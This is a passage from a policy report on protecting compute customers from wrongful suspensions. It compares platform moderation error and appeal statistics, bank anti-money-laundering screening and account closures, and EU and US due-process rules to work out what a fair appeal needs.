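| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

YouTube's row shows why accuracy is a nearly useless measure here. Taken at face value, the figures mean its software was right 98.9% of the time but caught only about one violation in 670. Because nearly all uploads are innocent, software that flags almost nothing is almost always right. A compute provider whose software flagged almost nothing could also truthfully advertise 99.9% accuracy.

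The precision column is more useful for innocent users, and it implies that between 0.2% and 14% of automated flags were wrong. But each platform chose its own sample and may define a correct decision differently. Facebook's 96% is also higher than the 91% in Meta's global report. Both figures can be right, because the 96% covers automated moderation in the EU and the 91% covers enforcement worldwide in a later period. But a reader who saw only the EU figure would think Facebook made about half as many mistakes as the global figure implies.

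TikTok's figures raise a similar doubt. In the last quarter of 2025 it removed 175.3 million videos worldwide and reinstated 8.4 million after further review, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That is 4.8%, twice the 2.4% error rate implied by its European precision figure, and it excludes any mistakes that nobody corrected. TikTok may make fewer mistakes in Europe. Social Media Today (2026) reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. Even a 2.4% error rate would mean some 2.3 million wrongful automated removals in those six months.

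Trujillo and colleagues advise caution with all of this data. They compared the platforms' reports with the EU's public database, where platforms must record each moderation decision, and found that the two often did not match. For posts it removed on its own initiative under its terms, YouTube reported about 30 million actions in one source and 170,000 in the other.

The law also requires platforms to report their software's accuracy in each of the EU's 24 official languages, which should show whether the software treats some groups worse. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke down their figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. It is therefore still hard to tell whether a platform is more likely to treat a Maltese speaker wrongly than a German speaker.

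### Why so many appeals succeed

Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that EU users appealed since the Digital Services Act took effect, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). That rate covers both posts and accounts, and is much higher than Anthropic's overturn rate, which has ranged from about 3% to 11%.

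A 30% reversal rate and 96% precision can both be correct, because users decide which cases enter the first figure. Suppose that 4% of removals are wrong, that 10% of the wronged users appeal, and that only 1% of the others do:

- wrongful removals that lead to an appeal: 4% × 10% = 0.40% of all removals
- correct removals that lead to an appeal: 96% × 1% = 0.96% of all removals

In that case, about 29% of the appeals concern a real mistake. If wronged users were no more likely to appeal than other users, the same reversal rate would mean that around 30% of all removals were wrong. The Commission's figure is consistent with both scenarios.

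Counting duplicate appeals can also change the approval rate. Tumblr approved 43% of its EU users' appeals in the first half of 2025, according to Automattic's *Report Appeals*, but 19% of the appeals were duplicates. Without those, the approval rate was 52%.

### Independent reviewers who never see the evidence

EU users can also take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The best-documented of these bodies is Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, which covers six platforms. Its decisions take 65 days on average and do not bind the platforms.

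From April 2025 to March 2026, the Centre made about 10,300 decisions. In 72% of them, the platform had not provided the material within 30 days and the user won by default. Counting the defaults, users won 88% of the time. In the cases that the Centre could examine, they won 59%. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) breaks the results down by type of dispute:

| Dispute | Eligible disputes | Reviewed with the material | Decided against the platform after review |
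|---|---|---|---|
| Platform removed a post | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform left up a post that someone had reported | nearly 5,000 | over 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform suspended an account | over 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% |

The last row is the most relevant to cloud customers but the least reliable. Users sent more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts, and the Centre properly reviewed about one in a hundred. Users chose whether to complain, and the platforms in effect chose which complaints the Centre could examine. If the platforms mostly sent files in which the violation was obvious, 35% is too low for the other complaints. It may also be too high for suspensions in general, since people who knew they had broken the rules had less reason to complain.

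The Centre asks platforms for the last post that led to the suspension, but they often replied that they could not find it or sent only the text of the user's profile. Even with that post, the Centre could struggle to judge a ban based on a year of smaller violations. It also does not accept disputes about hacked accounts or child abuse material, so it could not have heard a case like Ryan's or Mark's.

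A default win does little for the user, because the Centre has not found that the user was innocent and the platform can ignore the result. But the process can work when the platform cooperates. After TikTok suspended a Romanian user for hate speech, it sent the Centre the post, accepted the Centre's view that the post broke no rule, and told the Centre it had carried out the decision.

Other dispute bodies have met similar obstacles. Using 2025 data from several of them, Eder, Russo and colleagues found in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that how much platforms participate and share information limits what the system can achieve. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the Commission has also preliminarily found that Meta's own channels for challenging its decisions do not comply with the law.

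### What applies to compute customers

The percentages do not apply to data centres, because they describe posts that a second person can read in seconds, under rules about speech, on services with hundreds of millions of users. Meta's method applies only in part. A data centre might suspend ten large customers in a year, so it could re-examine every case instead of a sample, but ten cases would give a poor estimate of its error rate. If one of the ten suspensions was wrong, the true long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Regulators would need to pool results from many providers to learn much.

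The Appeals Centre's trouble with missing evidence applies more directly. In an ownership dispute, an outside reviewer could look at company registers and shareholder agreements, which the customer can supply even if the provider is silent. A dispute about what the chips were running is harder to review. If the provider's software raised an alarm based on power readings and the provider kept the alarm but not the readings, the reviewer would have no evidence to examine. The customer may have its own logs, but a suspension can lock it out of the servers that hold them.

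Human reviewers can also miss mistakes in either setting. Google's moderators, the moderator who checked Ryan's case, and DigitalOcean's second reviewer all upheld mistaken decisions.

Differences between groups could matter more for compute than for social media, because the export rules treat customers differently depending on their country of ownership. A company with Chinese shareholders will go through more checks than one without, and some of its records will be in a language the reviewer cannot read. Providers could report mistaken suspensions by the customer's country and the language of its documents. They would probably need precise instructions, since most of the eight platforms in Europe did not give a full breakdown by language even when the law required one.

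## What banks show about customer checks

Egan and Heim modelled their scheme on banking, and Commerce followed the American bank rule closely in its 2024 proposal for cloud providers. Banks have reported customers to the US government under the Bank Secrecy Act since the 1970s, and now file millions of reports a year. Published figures cover most of the steps between a customer's first deposit and a police investigation, but there is much less data on how many innocent customers lose their accounts.

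### From the identity check to the closed account

Suppose a wholesaler in El Paso, Texas, sells used clothes by the pallet to traders who cross from Mexico and pay in cash. Before opening an account, the bank collects the company's name, address and identification number, and identifies one person who runs it and anyone who owns at least 25% of it. The bank then asks what the company does and profiles the transactions it expects. Because the company handles a lot of cash and has foreign buyers, the bank will probably rate it as high risk, ask for more documents and review the account more often. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018), a study of banks near the Mexican border conducted by Congress's audit agency, describes these steps.

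The bank also checks the sanctions list of the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) for the names of the company, its owners and the people the company pays.

Once the account is open, the bank monitors it. Large banks usually do this with software. The bank must report every cash transaction above $10,000, even if it does not look suspicious. The software also looks for patterns, such as repeated deposits just under that limit, and for activity that does not fit the customer's profile. If the wholesaler normally deposits $20,000 a week but deposits $60,000 one week in December, the software may raise an alert.

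*Agency Information Collection Activities* (2020), from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports, describes what happens next. An employee decides whether the alert is a false positive. If it seems to point to a real risk, the bank gathers more information and opens a case. A more senior employee or a committee then decides whether to file a suspicious activity report. If they decide against it, the bank records why.

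The legal test for filing is broad. GAO explains that a bank must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it suspects a crime, or if the transaction is unusual for the customer and the bank has examined the facts and knows of no reasonable explanation. The wholesaler's deposits could meet this test if nobody at the bank realises that coat sales rise in winter.

No law requires the bank to close an account after filing a report. If the activity continues, the bank can keep the account open and file a follow-up report every 90 days.

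### What each stage yields

The best-known figures come from *Getting to Effectiveness*, the Bank Policy Institute's 2018 survey of 19 banks. The Institute represents large banks and considers the reporting system outdated, so it has an interest in showing that much of the work is wasted. In 2017 the surveyed banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Banks that kept track said law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of their reports.

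The survey also found that banks filed a report in 42% of the cases they opened, on average. That allows a rough estimate of the number of cases:

640,000 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 1.5 million

| Stage | Number in 2017 | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 16 million | |
| Cases | about 1.5 million | about 10% |
| Suspicious activity reports | 640,000 | 42% |
| Follow-up by law enforcement | about 26,000 | 4% |

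The last row is approximate because it applies a median to a total. FinCEN also notes that the survey counted only money laundering alerts, while the reports covered fraud as well. Fewer than 4% of the alerts therefore led to a report.

Official figures show that financial institutions of all kinds filed about 2.75 million suspicious activity reports in 2019, nearly half of them from ten companies. The total rose to 4.8 million in fiscal year 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

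A report can be useful even if no investigator calls the bank. Police and other agencies searched FinCEN's database of bank filings 63.9 million times in fiscal 2025. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) says that 11.7% of the criminal investigations it opened that year began with such a filing, but that a bank had filed a suspicious activity report on the main subject in nearly 80% of its criminal investigations. Bank reports therefore seem to help with existing investigations more often than they start new ones.

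The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) arrested 5,957 people "tied to" bank filings in the same year, and courts convicted 2,795. FinCEN does not say how many of them the FBI would have caught without the filings.

Critics read the same figures more harshly. Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, estimates that filings started only about 275 IRS investigations in 2025. The title's comparison is unfair, because most of the 28.7 million filings were routine notices of large cash transactions and the IRS is one of hundreds of agencies that use the database. But the 4.8 million suspicious activity reports alone still amount to about 17,000 for each IRS investigation.

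The government can't settle the argument because it lacks the data. Law enforcement agencies usually don't record whether a report was useful, according to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022). GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found no comprehensive figures on how investigations across the government end, and found that only 2% to 10% of the people FinCEN surveyed about its services between 2018 and 2022 replied. After a bank files a report, it typically "hears nothing more", according to the American Bankers Association, so it can't learn which of its suspicions were wrong.

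None of these figures measures wrongful closures. When an analyst clears an alert in ten minutes, the bank has wasted that time, but the customer never knows. A report that nobody follows up may concern an innocent customer, or a money launderer whom the police had no time to investigate. Many of the customers in such reports also keep their accounts. The 4% follow-up rate therefore doesn't show that 96% of reported customers were innocent, or that banks had wronged them. Calculating the share of closures that were wrongful would require a count of closed accounts and a finding on which of those customers had done nothing wrong. Banks can supply the count, but nobody has published such findings.

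Cloud providers' statistics could easily mislead in the same way. A provider with thousands of false alerts may have harmed nobody if its staff cleared them all before acting.

### A name on a list

Sanctions screening produces even fewer true matches. The banks in the Bank Policy Institute survey reported a median true-match rate of 0.00004%, or one in 2.5 million, and some found no true matches among their customers. The median is presumably a share of everything they screened, which would make it a base rate. At that rate, a name check that wrongly flagged only one innocent name in 1,000 would produce about 2,500 false matches for every true one. The banks employed more than 915 people to do sanctions screening.

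TransUnion compared only first and last names when it checked Sergio Ramirez against the OFAC database. The alert on his credit report stated "INPUT NAME MATCHES NAME ON THE OFAC DATABASE", as JD Supra quotes it. The car salesman, not TransUnion, refused to sell to Ramirez, because he treated a weak clue as a finding. A data centre that buys its ownership checks from an outside company could likewise treat a "possible Chinese parent" as a finding.

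Ramirez sued on behalf of everyone with such an alert. The jury's award included punitive damages of $6,353.08 for each of the 8,185 people, or about $52 million in total. The appeal court cut the punitive damages to $3,936.88 each, or about $32 million, in a ruling that TransUnion (2020) attached to its petition to the Supreme Court.

In 2021 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the whole award, by then about $40 million. It held that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses could sue over its careless matching. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but no business had received it. The parties later settled, and according to the debt collectors' association ACA International, the settlement covered people whose alerts TransUnion admitted sending out and others who could show that it had sent theirs.

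The Court's distinction is similar to the one between an alert and a closed account. By its reasoning, a cloud customer with a false flag in its file might have no claim in federal court until the provider acts on the flag or shares it with others. The customer may not learn of the flag before then. Ramirez also relied on a consumer credit reporting law, whereas most large compute customers are companies.

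### Why banks drop innocent customers

Profitability is the main reason for de-risking, the dropping of whole categories of customers, according to U.S. Treasury's *Fact Sheet* (2023).

Checks can cost more than a small account brings in. In a Bank Policy Institute survey, banks took 21.41 hours on average to complete a suspicious activity report, about ten times FinCEN's estimate, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings*. At $50 an hour, one report costs about $1,070. If the wholesaler's account earns the bank $1,000 a year, a single report costs more than the year's earnings, even if everyone at the bank believes the wholesaler is honest.

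Fines are the other reason. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025, on TD Bank, a cash-transport company and a casino in California. One bank's representative told GAO that the bank stayed out of a border town where it could have done a lot of business, because penalties for failures there might shut down the whole bank. Several others said recent enforcement had made them more cautious about which businesses they accepted.

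US law also protects a bank from lawsuits by a customer over filing a suspicious activity report. The protection does not cover closing the account, but banks' contracts generally let them do that, and regulators generally do not tell banks which accounts to keep.

The formula for acting on a doubtful flag shows how these incentives combine. Suppose the bank loses $1,000 in profit if it closes the innocent wholesaler's account, and can expect to lose $50,000 in fines if it keeps a launderer's. If it counts only its own losses, it should close the account when the probability of laundering exceeds:

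1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 50,000) ≈ 2%

If the bank also had to pay for $200,000 of damage to an innocent wholesaler, the threshold would rise to about 80%. These figures are invented. In practice, banks rarely pay for such damage.

GAO's survey suggests that many banks respond to these incentives. GAO estimated that 80% of banks near the border had limited or refused accounts for some types of business because those customers drew closer attention from regulators. Some bank employees also told GAO they had filed suspicious activity reports on activity they did not find suspicious, to avoid criticism from examiners.

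This defensive reporting puts customers at risk because reports often lead to account closures. An estimated 93% of banks near the border had closed accounts because of suspicious activity reports. Three of the 19 banks that GAO interviewed generally closed an account automatically after a set number of reports, between one and four. If such a bank also reports defensively, it can close a customer's account even though nobody there suspected wrongdoing.

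### Who loses accounts

Banks near the Mexican border dropped cash-intensive small businesses, such as shops, restaurants and used-car dealers, more often than any other type of business customer. More than 70% of the banks closed such accounts between 2014 and 2016. About half had closed accounts of businesses that traded across the border. One bank stopped serving used-clothing wholesalers because it could not trace the source of their buyers' cash.

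This explanation is reasonable, and some of those wholesalers may have been laundering money. But the bank dropped the whole trade because it could not tell which ones. The Bank Policy Institute survey gives a rough idea of how many innocent customers such a policy can affect. The institute's members had about 2.36 million customers they considered high risk. Banks filed a suspicious activity report on a median of about 6% of them in 2017, and law enforcement followed up on 0.3%. At that rate, a bank that dropped all its high-risk customers would lose more than 15 it had not reported that year for every one it had reported.

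Some banks told GAO that they had closed a total of about 46,000 personal accounts and 9,000 business accounts nationwide in 2016 over money-laundering risk. One very large bank closed most of the personal accounts. At the largest banks, the closures made up less than half a percent of all accounts. The figures leave out banks that didn't answer GAO's question, and they don't show how many of the customers had done anything wrong.

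The Treasury's 2023 strategy on de-risking lists other groups that banks have often dropped. According to Davis Polk's *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy*, they include small and medium-sized money transmitters, which many migrants use to send money home. The list also includes charities that work in dangerous countries and foreign banks with few transactions. These customers bring in little money and take a lot of work to check.

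The most-quoted British figure is larger but harder to interpret. In February 2024 a committee of MPs said that eight banks had closed 2.7% of their small business accounts in a year (Treasury Committee, *New de-banking figures show more than 140,000 business accounts closed*, 2024). The Press and Journal puts the total at 141,620 of about 5.3 million accounts, and reports that Lloyds and NatWest attributed the vast majority of their closures to concerns about financial crime and fraud.

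HSBC, by contrast, closed more than 26,000 accounts, but about two thirds were dormant or belonged to customers whose "financial viability" was in doubt, according to The Independent's *More than 140,000 businesses debanked by major lenders over past year*. Closing a dormant account does little harm. Together, the banks attributed at least 4,214 closures, about 3% of their total, to "risk appetite", meaning the customer was riskier than the bank wanted. That category is closest to de-risking, though banks may also have dropped groups of customers and recorded the reason as financial crime.

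In the Treasury Committee's *Small businesses are facing 'needlessly tougher' circumstances*, MPs complained that banks had refused lawful businesses, including defence firms, pawnbrokers and amusement-machine companies, because of their trade. The MPs also found that banks often gave little or no notice.

### Reports the bank must keep secret

American law forbids a bank from telling a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report. In Britain, a bank employee who tips off a customer about a report may be committing a crime. These rules make sense because a launderer who learns of a report can move the money and destroy records before the police arrive.

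Secrecy takes away most of the value of an appeal for an innocent customer. The wholesaler could explain the December deposits by sending the bank its invoices for coats. But if the bank writes only that it has reviewed the account and decided to close it, the wholesaler doesn't know that the deposits caused the problem. It might send tax returns, which don't explain the deposits, and lose the appeal.

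The secrecy can also spread to closures that have nothing to do with crime. If a bank explained every closure except those that followed a report, customers who got no explanation would know that it had filed one. It is therefore safest for the bank to explain as little as possible to everyone. City AM's *More than 140,000 small business accounts were ‘debanked’ last year* notes that banks often cite financial crime as the reason they can tell customers little or nothing about a closure.

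The law requires the bank to keep the report secret, but the bank can still ask the customer about the deposits before filing it, as part of its normal checks. An estimated 80% of banks near the Mexican border told GAO that they had closed accounts because customers did not respond adequately to requests for information. Some of those customers presumably had something to hide, but others may not have realised how serious the request was, like the Google Cloud customer who missed an email in 2023.

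### Reforms in Britain and the United States

A British customer whose bank account is closed can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers and small businesses. Its decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it. Regulation Tomorrow's *Treasury Committee publishes information from FOS showing increase in debanking complaints* (2024) reports that, in the most recent year it covers, the ombudsman decided 36% of complaints about closures in the customer's favour, up from 27% or less in each of the three previous years. Complaints about closures linked to financial crime or to politically exposed people had almost trebled since 2020/21.

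The 36% figure shows that an outside reviewer often disagrees with banks about closures they have already defended to the customer. Like the overturn rates of online platforms, it is not the share of decisions that were wrong, because the ombudsman can also uphold a complaint when the bank had good reason to close the account but handled the closure badly.

Britain has since slowed account closures. For contracts made from 28 April 2026, a bank must normally give at least 90 days' notice, up from two months. It must also give a specific written explanation so the customer can challenge the decision, according to A&O Shearman's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*. Financial Institutions News adds that older contracts stay under the two-month rule and that its wording has caused confusion.

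For a customer under suspicion, the exceptions matter more than the rule. A bank does not have to give the notice if it has "reasonable grounds to suspect" serious crime. The government had first proposed a stricter test that required a reasonable belief. The bank is also exempt if the customer gave false information and the bank would not have accepted the customer without it. TLT's *Legislative changes impacting payment account terms and processes* also lists cases in which money-laundering rules require the bank to stop doing business with the customer, which can happen when the bank cannot complete its identity or ownership checks.

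The 90-day notice period therefore mainly protects customers whom the bank has dropped for commercial reasons. An honest company that cannot document its owners may get no notice. HM Treasury's *Payment service contract termination rule changes* described this flexibility as "limited" and said banks already had experience of balancing their duties.

In the United States, by contrast, President Trump signed an order on "fair banking" in August 2025 that told regulators to remove "reputational risk" from their guidance and examination manuals (White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025)). Examiners could use that risk as grounds to criticise a bank for serving a lawful but unpopular customer. The Small Business Administration then told lenders to look for customers they had wrongly dropped and reinstate them, according to Spencer Fane's *The Debanking Minefield* (2026).

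That December, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises the largest national banks, published preliminary findings on nine of them. OCC (2025) found that between 2020 and 2023 all nine had restricted or given extra review to some lawful industries, including oil and gas, firearms, tobacco and digital assets. Extra review is much milder than refusal, and the findings do not include the number of customers who lost an account. The agency was also carrying out a presidential order that assumed the problem existed, so a count of affected customers would have been more persuasive than a list of policies.

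In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) banned their examiners from criticising a bank over reputation risk. The rule also bars examiners from pressing a bank to close an account because of the customer's political or religious views, or solely because the customer's lawful business is politically disfavoured (OCC (2026)). It took effect on 9 June. The Federal Reserve had proposed a similar rule in February, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule* (2026).

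These rules will help some customers, because about 68% of the border banks that had closed accounts over money-laundering risk cited the reputational risk of the customer type as a reason. But the rules restrict regulators and do not give customers a right to reasons, notice or an appeal. A bank can still close the clothing wholesaler's account over money-laundering risk, and examiners can still criticise the bank for missing a launderer.

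Changing the money-laundering rules would do more for such customers. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed judging banks' programmes more by their results. If examiners stopped penalising banks for every missed report, banks would have less reason to file reports just to protect themselves, though they would still worry about large fines.

### How far compute resembles banking

Data centres have the same one-sided incentives as banks, since they can lose their supply of American chips by serving the wrong customer but lose only the rent by refusing an innocent one. Both also have to trace owners through chains of companies, often using documents the customer supplies. The data centre's task is harder, because a bank can use its 25% threshold to decide which owners to look for, while the ultimate-parent test contains no percentage.

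Secrecy could become a problem in cloud computing too. The November rule does not appear to stop a data centre from telling a customer why it has doubts about the customer's owners. But if governments adopt Egan and Heim's idea that providers should report suspicious customers, investigators will want those reports kept secret for the same reasons as in banking.

A customer just large enough to reach the November rule's threshold pays about $2.7 million a month. A careful review taking 21 hours of staff time at $50 an hour would cost less than 0.05% of that. The provider can afford to check such a customer properly, so the main reason banks give up on small accounts does not apply, though the fear of penalties remains. A small cloud customer that pays $200 a month is in much the same position as the wholesaler, since the same review would cost the provider more than five months of the customer's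 payments.

Banks also have more guidance. American banks follow common rules on what to collect and when to report, and examiners visit them every 12 to 18 months. FinCEN published a dozen alerts, notices and studies in fiscal 2025 on how criminals move money. More than 7,200 financial institutions have registered to share suspicions with one another, as the law permits, although only about 1.4% of suspicious activity reports that year mentioned such sharing. Data centres have no such common procedure. One may reject ownership records that another would accept, and the customer has no standard to show which is right.

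Banks can also learn from decades of money-laundering convictions, even if they rarely hear back about the reports they file. The rule on renting chips abroad took effect only in November 2026, so cloud providers have almost no confirmed violations to learn from. Software trained on so few examples would probably rely on proxies such as nationality or an unusual ownership structure, which many innocent customers share.

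The biggest difference is that a bank can report a suspicious customer and lawfully keep the account open while the police decide whether to investigate. Under section 744.24, data centres do not have this option, because reporting a customer does not replace a licence. In this respect the rule is closer to sanctions screening, where a bank must stop if it finds a true match. But a bank can usually check a possible match by comparing birth dates, while a data centre may need weeks to establish who ultimately owns a company.

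## What a fair appeal needs

A right to appeal can be of little use to a customer if one part of the process is missing. Google gave Andrew Ayer of SSLMate a way to complain in 2024, but he had to write from an email address that the suspension had disabled. A British company that loses its bank account can go to the ombudsman, but it may not know which payment it has to explain.

### The parts, and what each one costs

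A fair appeal starts with notice. The provider has to tell the customer what has happened, or is about to happen, through a channel that the suspension leaves open, such as the phone number of a named person. Notice alone is enough when the customer can fix the problem without help, as with a stolen access key or an overlooked request for documents. Giving notice takes almost no staff time, but it also warns guilty customers.

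A statement of reasons sets out the facts the provider relied on and the rule it applied. This is the best protection against mistaken identity and mistaken ownership, because a company usually has better information about its owners than any database. If the provider writes that a manufacturer in Shenzhen appears to own the customer's parent, the customer can reply with a share register. How much secrecy a provider loses by giving reasons depends on the evidence. Citing a public company register reveals nothing secret, but disclosing the pattern of power use that a provider looks for to spot disguised training would help the next evader hide it.

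The customer may also need to see the evidence, because it can be wrong. The provider has to keep the evidence it holds, such as a database extract or a series of power readings, for as long as the customer can appeal. The customer also needs read-only access to its own files on the locked servers, although a guilty customer could use that access to copy out a finished model.

Someone who did not make the decision should then review the case. A new reviewer catches errors of judgement, and can catch errors of fact by consulting sources that the first reviewer did not use. The review takes hours, and a small data centre may also have to pay an outside reviewer, because the only employee who understands company ownership may be the one who ordered the suspension.

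A deadline keeps a correct reversal from coming too late to help, though it doesn't catch errors. There must also be a consequence for missing it. If service resumes automatically when the provider misses the deadline, a customer who broke the rules can win because the provider is short of staff. For serious suspicions, it seems safer to send an overdue case to a senior manager or an outside body. Very short deadlines can make reviews less careful, since a reviewer with ten minutes left will tend to uphold the automated decision.

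If service continues during the appeal, an innocent customer loses little, even when the reviewer never finds the mistake. Continued service protects innocent customers more than any other part of a fair appeal, but it also carries the most security risk.

The reviewer also needs the power to reverse the decision, and to reduce the penalty when the finding was right but the penalty was too harsh. A reversal has to include correcting the record that caused the flag, or the software may lock the account again, as it did to Raisup.

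Finally, the provider has to repair the damage. It has to restart what it stopped, which took most of the eight hours in Railway's case. It also has to correct any report it sent to the government and any warning it shared with other providers. Otherwise, a customer who wins the appeal may still fail the next company's check. These repairs take staff time but don't require the provider to reveal anything secret.

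### A test from a benefits case

A provider that adopted every safeguard in full would be slow and easy to exploit, so it needs a way to choose. American courts use a test from the US Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. George Eldridge received disability benefits. After reading his answers to a questionnaire and reports from two doctors, a state agency told him it believed his disability had ended and invited him to reply. He disagreed in writing, and the benefits stopped. He could have a hearing afterwards, but he argued that the government owed him one before the benefits stopped.

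The Court weighed three factors:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure would produce a mistake, and the probable value of adding more procedure;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the extra steps.

Eldridge lost 6 to 2. Justice Lewis Powell wrote the opinion, according to Constitutional Law Reporter. The benefits did not depend on financial need, so the Court assumed that most recipients could survive without them for a while. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), by contrast, it had required a hearing before the state cut off welfare payments, because recipients might have nothing else to live on. Disability decisions also rested mainly on medical reports, which an official could assess on paper. *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that relief was fully retroactive, so someone who won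 the later hearing received all the missed payments.

A compute customer differs most from Eldridge on the last point. A provider can refund unused chip-hours, but it can't undo the week the customer's product was offline or bring back the clients who left. A large developer with plenty of cash may survive that week, but a start-up with two months' money is closer to the welfare recipients in *Goldberg*. The first factor therefore favours a hearing before the cut-off, or at least before the damage becomes permanent.

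The second factor depends on the kind of error. Ownership disputes resemble Eldridge's case because they depend on documents. A written exchange and a phone call will settle many of them, and an oral hearing with witnesses would add little. A dispute about what the chips were doing is harder to settle on paper, so the customer gains more from seeing the readings and explaining them to an engineer. The Court also warned against judging a procedure by its reversal rate, which the two sides in *Mathews* had calculated as 3.3% and 58.6% for the same system by using different denominators.

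The third factor covers the public interest in stopping a violator quickly, as well as the provider's costs. Together the factors give a rough rule. An extra safeguard is worth having when:

(fall in the chance of a wrongful suspension) × (harm from one) > (cost of the delay) + (cost of disclosure)

The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected soon after the decision that this kind of calculation values accuracy but ignores dignity, which people lose when someone decides their fate without listening to them. That matters less for a company than for a person like Eldridge. The calculation is also hard to use in practice. Nobody has measured most of these quantities for compute, so two honest designers can put in different numbers and reach opposite answers.

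The test is also only a guide for providers, because the Constitution's guarantee of due process binds governments. A private data centre that cuts off a customer under its own contract owes the customer nothing under *Mathews*. A foreign company with no property or presence in the United States generally cannot claim that guarantee even against the US government, and many of the customers under the November rule will be in that position.

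### What the Digital Services Act gives a cloud customer

The European Union does impose some of these duties on private companies. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a company that hosts other people's information must give a statement of reasons when it suspends or ends a service or closes an account. *Fair Moderation Process* (Husovec, 2024) explains that this duty covers all hosting services, even very small ones. The statement must include the type of restriction, the facts behind it, the legal or contractual ground, and the ways to challenge it. If relevant, it must also give the restriction's duration and disclose the use of automation. The provider must send it by the time the restriction begins.

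Cloud computing counts as hosting, at least when the customer stores its data or programs with the provider. The Act also covers providers outside the EU if they have many customers there or target the EU market, so a Malaysian data centre that markets itself in Poland has the same duties as one in Dublin.

The rights that come after the statement of reasons are much narrower. Article 20 requires a free internal complaints system. Users have at least six months to complain, and the company cannot leave the decision entirely to software. Article 21 lets them take the dispute to a certified outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which normally has 90 days to decide. Both articles apply only to online platforms, meaning hosting services that also spread their users' information to the public, and most small companies are exempt. The EU's *Digital Services Act* (European Parliament and Council,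 2022) explains in a recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles) that cloud services acting as infrastructure for a website or app do not in themselves spread information to the public. A company that rents chips to a developer is therefore a hosting service but not a platform. It may have to give the developer reasons, but the Act does not require it to hear an appeal.

Whether the provider must even give reasons depends on why it suspended the customer. Article 17 covers restrictions imposed because "information provided by the recipient" is illegal or breaks the provider's terms, according to *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a copy of the articles from the compliance firm Prighter. Export rules are mostly about who the customer is, so several kinds of suspension do not fit this wording well.

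| Why the provider suspends | Does Article 17 apply? |
|---|---|
| The customer hosts a website that sells stolen card numbers | Yes |
| The customer trains a model that the terms forbid | Probably, if the customer's conduct counts as well as its files |
| The customer sent the provider a forged share register | Arguable, since the customer provided the document, but as part of an identity check |
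| The customer's ultimate parent is in a listed country | Probably not |
| The provider cannot find out who owns the customer | Probably not |

The answers in the table are interpretations of the Act, and a court could disagree. Husovec argues that "content" in the Act is shorthand for what users do as well as what they store, which supports the second row and might cover a ban for mining cryptocurrency. Official summaries differ. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes a statement of reasons as required when providers restrict access to a user's content. The *obligations for providers of hosting services*, from Bulgaria's Communications Regulation Commission, is broader and mentions any restriction on a profile for breaking the general terms. A customer whose provider bars covered companies in its terms could cite the Bulgarian summary, but the Act's own wording is against that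 reading.

A provider does not have to send a statement about deceptive bulk advertising, or if it has no electronic contact details for the customer. It also does not have to explain a decision that follows an order from a national authority under Article 9, because that article has its own rules on informing the user. Article 9 concerns authorities in EU member states, so an order from the US Commerce Department would not trigger the exception.

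Husovec has some sympathy for the view that the strength of these rights should depend on how much harm the decision does, with full dispute procedures for closed accounts and much less for a warning label. That approach would suit compute well. Under Article 17, a statement of reasons must have the same minimum contents whether a company hides one photo or shuts off 800 chips.

### The EU's rules for business users

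An older EU law comes closer to what a business customer needs. The Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 protects companies that sell through app stores, marketplaces and similar services. Article 4, as Better Regulation quotes it, requires the platform to give reasons before or when it restricts or suspends sales of particular goods or services. To end the whole service, the platform must give its reasons at least 30 days in advance. The business can explain its side through an internal complaints system under Article 11, and if the platform reverses its decision, it must reinstate the business promptly and give back access to its data.

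The regulation doesn't protect compute customers, because it covers only services that help businesses reach consumers. A data centre rents out machines and has no part in its customers' sales. Platforms can also give less than 30 days' notice when a legal duty forces them to act sooner, much as British banks can skip the 90 days' notice when they suspect serious crime.

The regulation is still in force, but the European Commission has proposed repealing it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from April, even the Commission's version would keep the articles on suspensions and complaints until the end of 2032. The Council's presidency preferred to amend the regulation, keeping some other articles, such as those on contract terms and rankings, with no end date, but still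 letting the two on suspensions and complaints expire at the end of 2032. The presidency stood by this compromise in June, and the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) adds a review of the surviving articles every three years.

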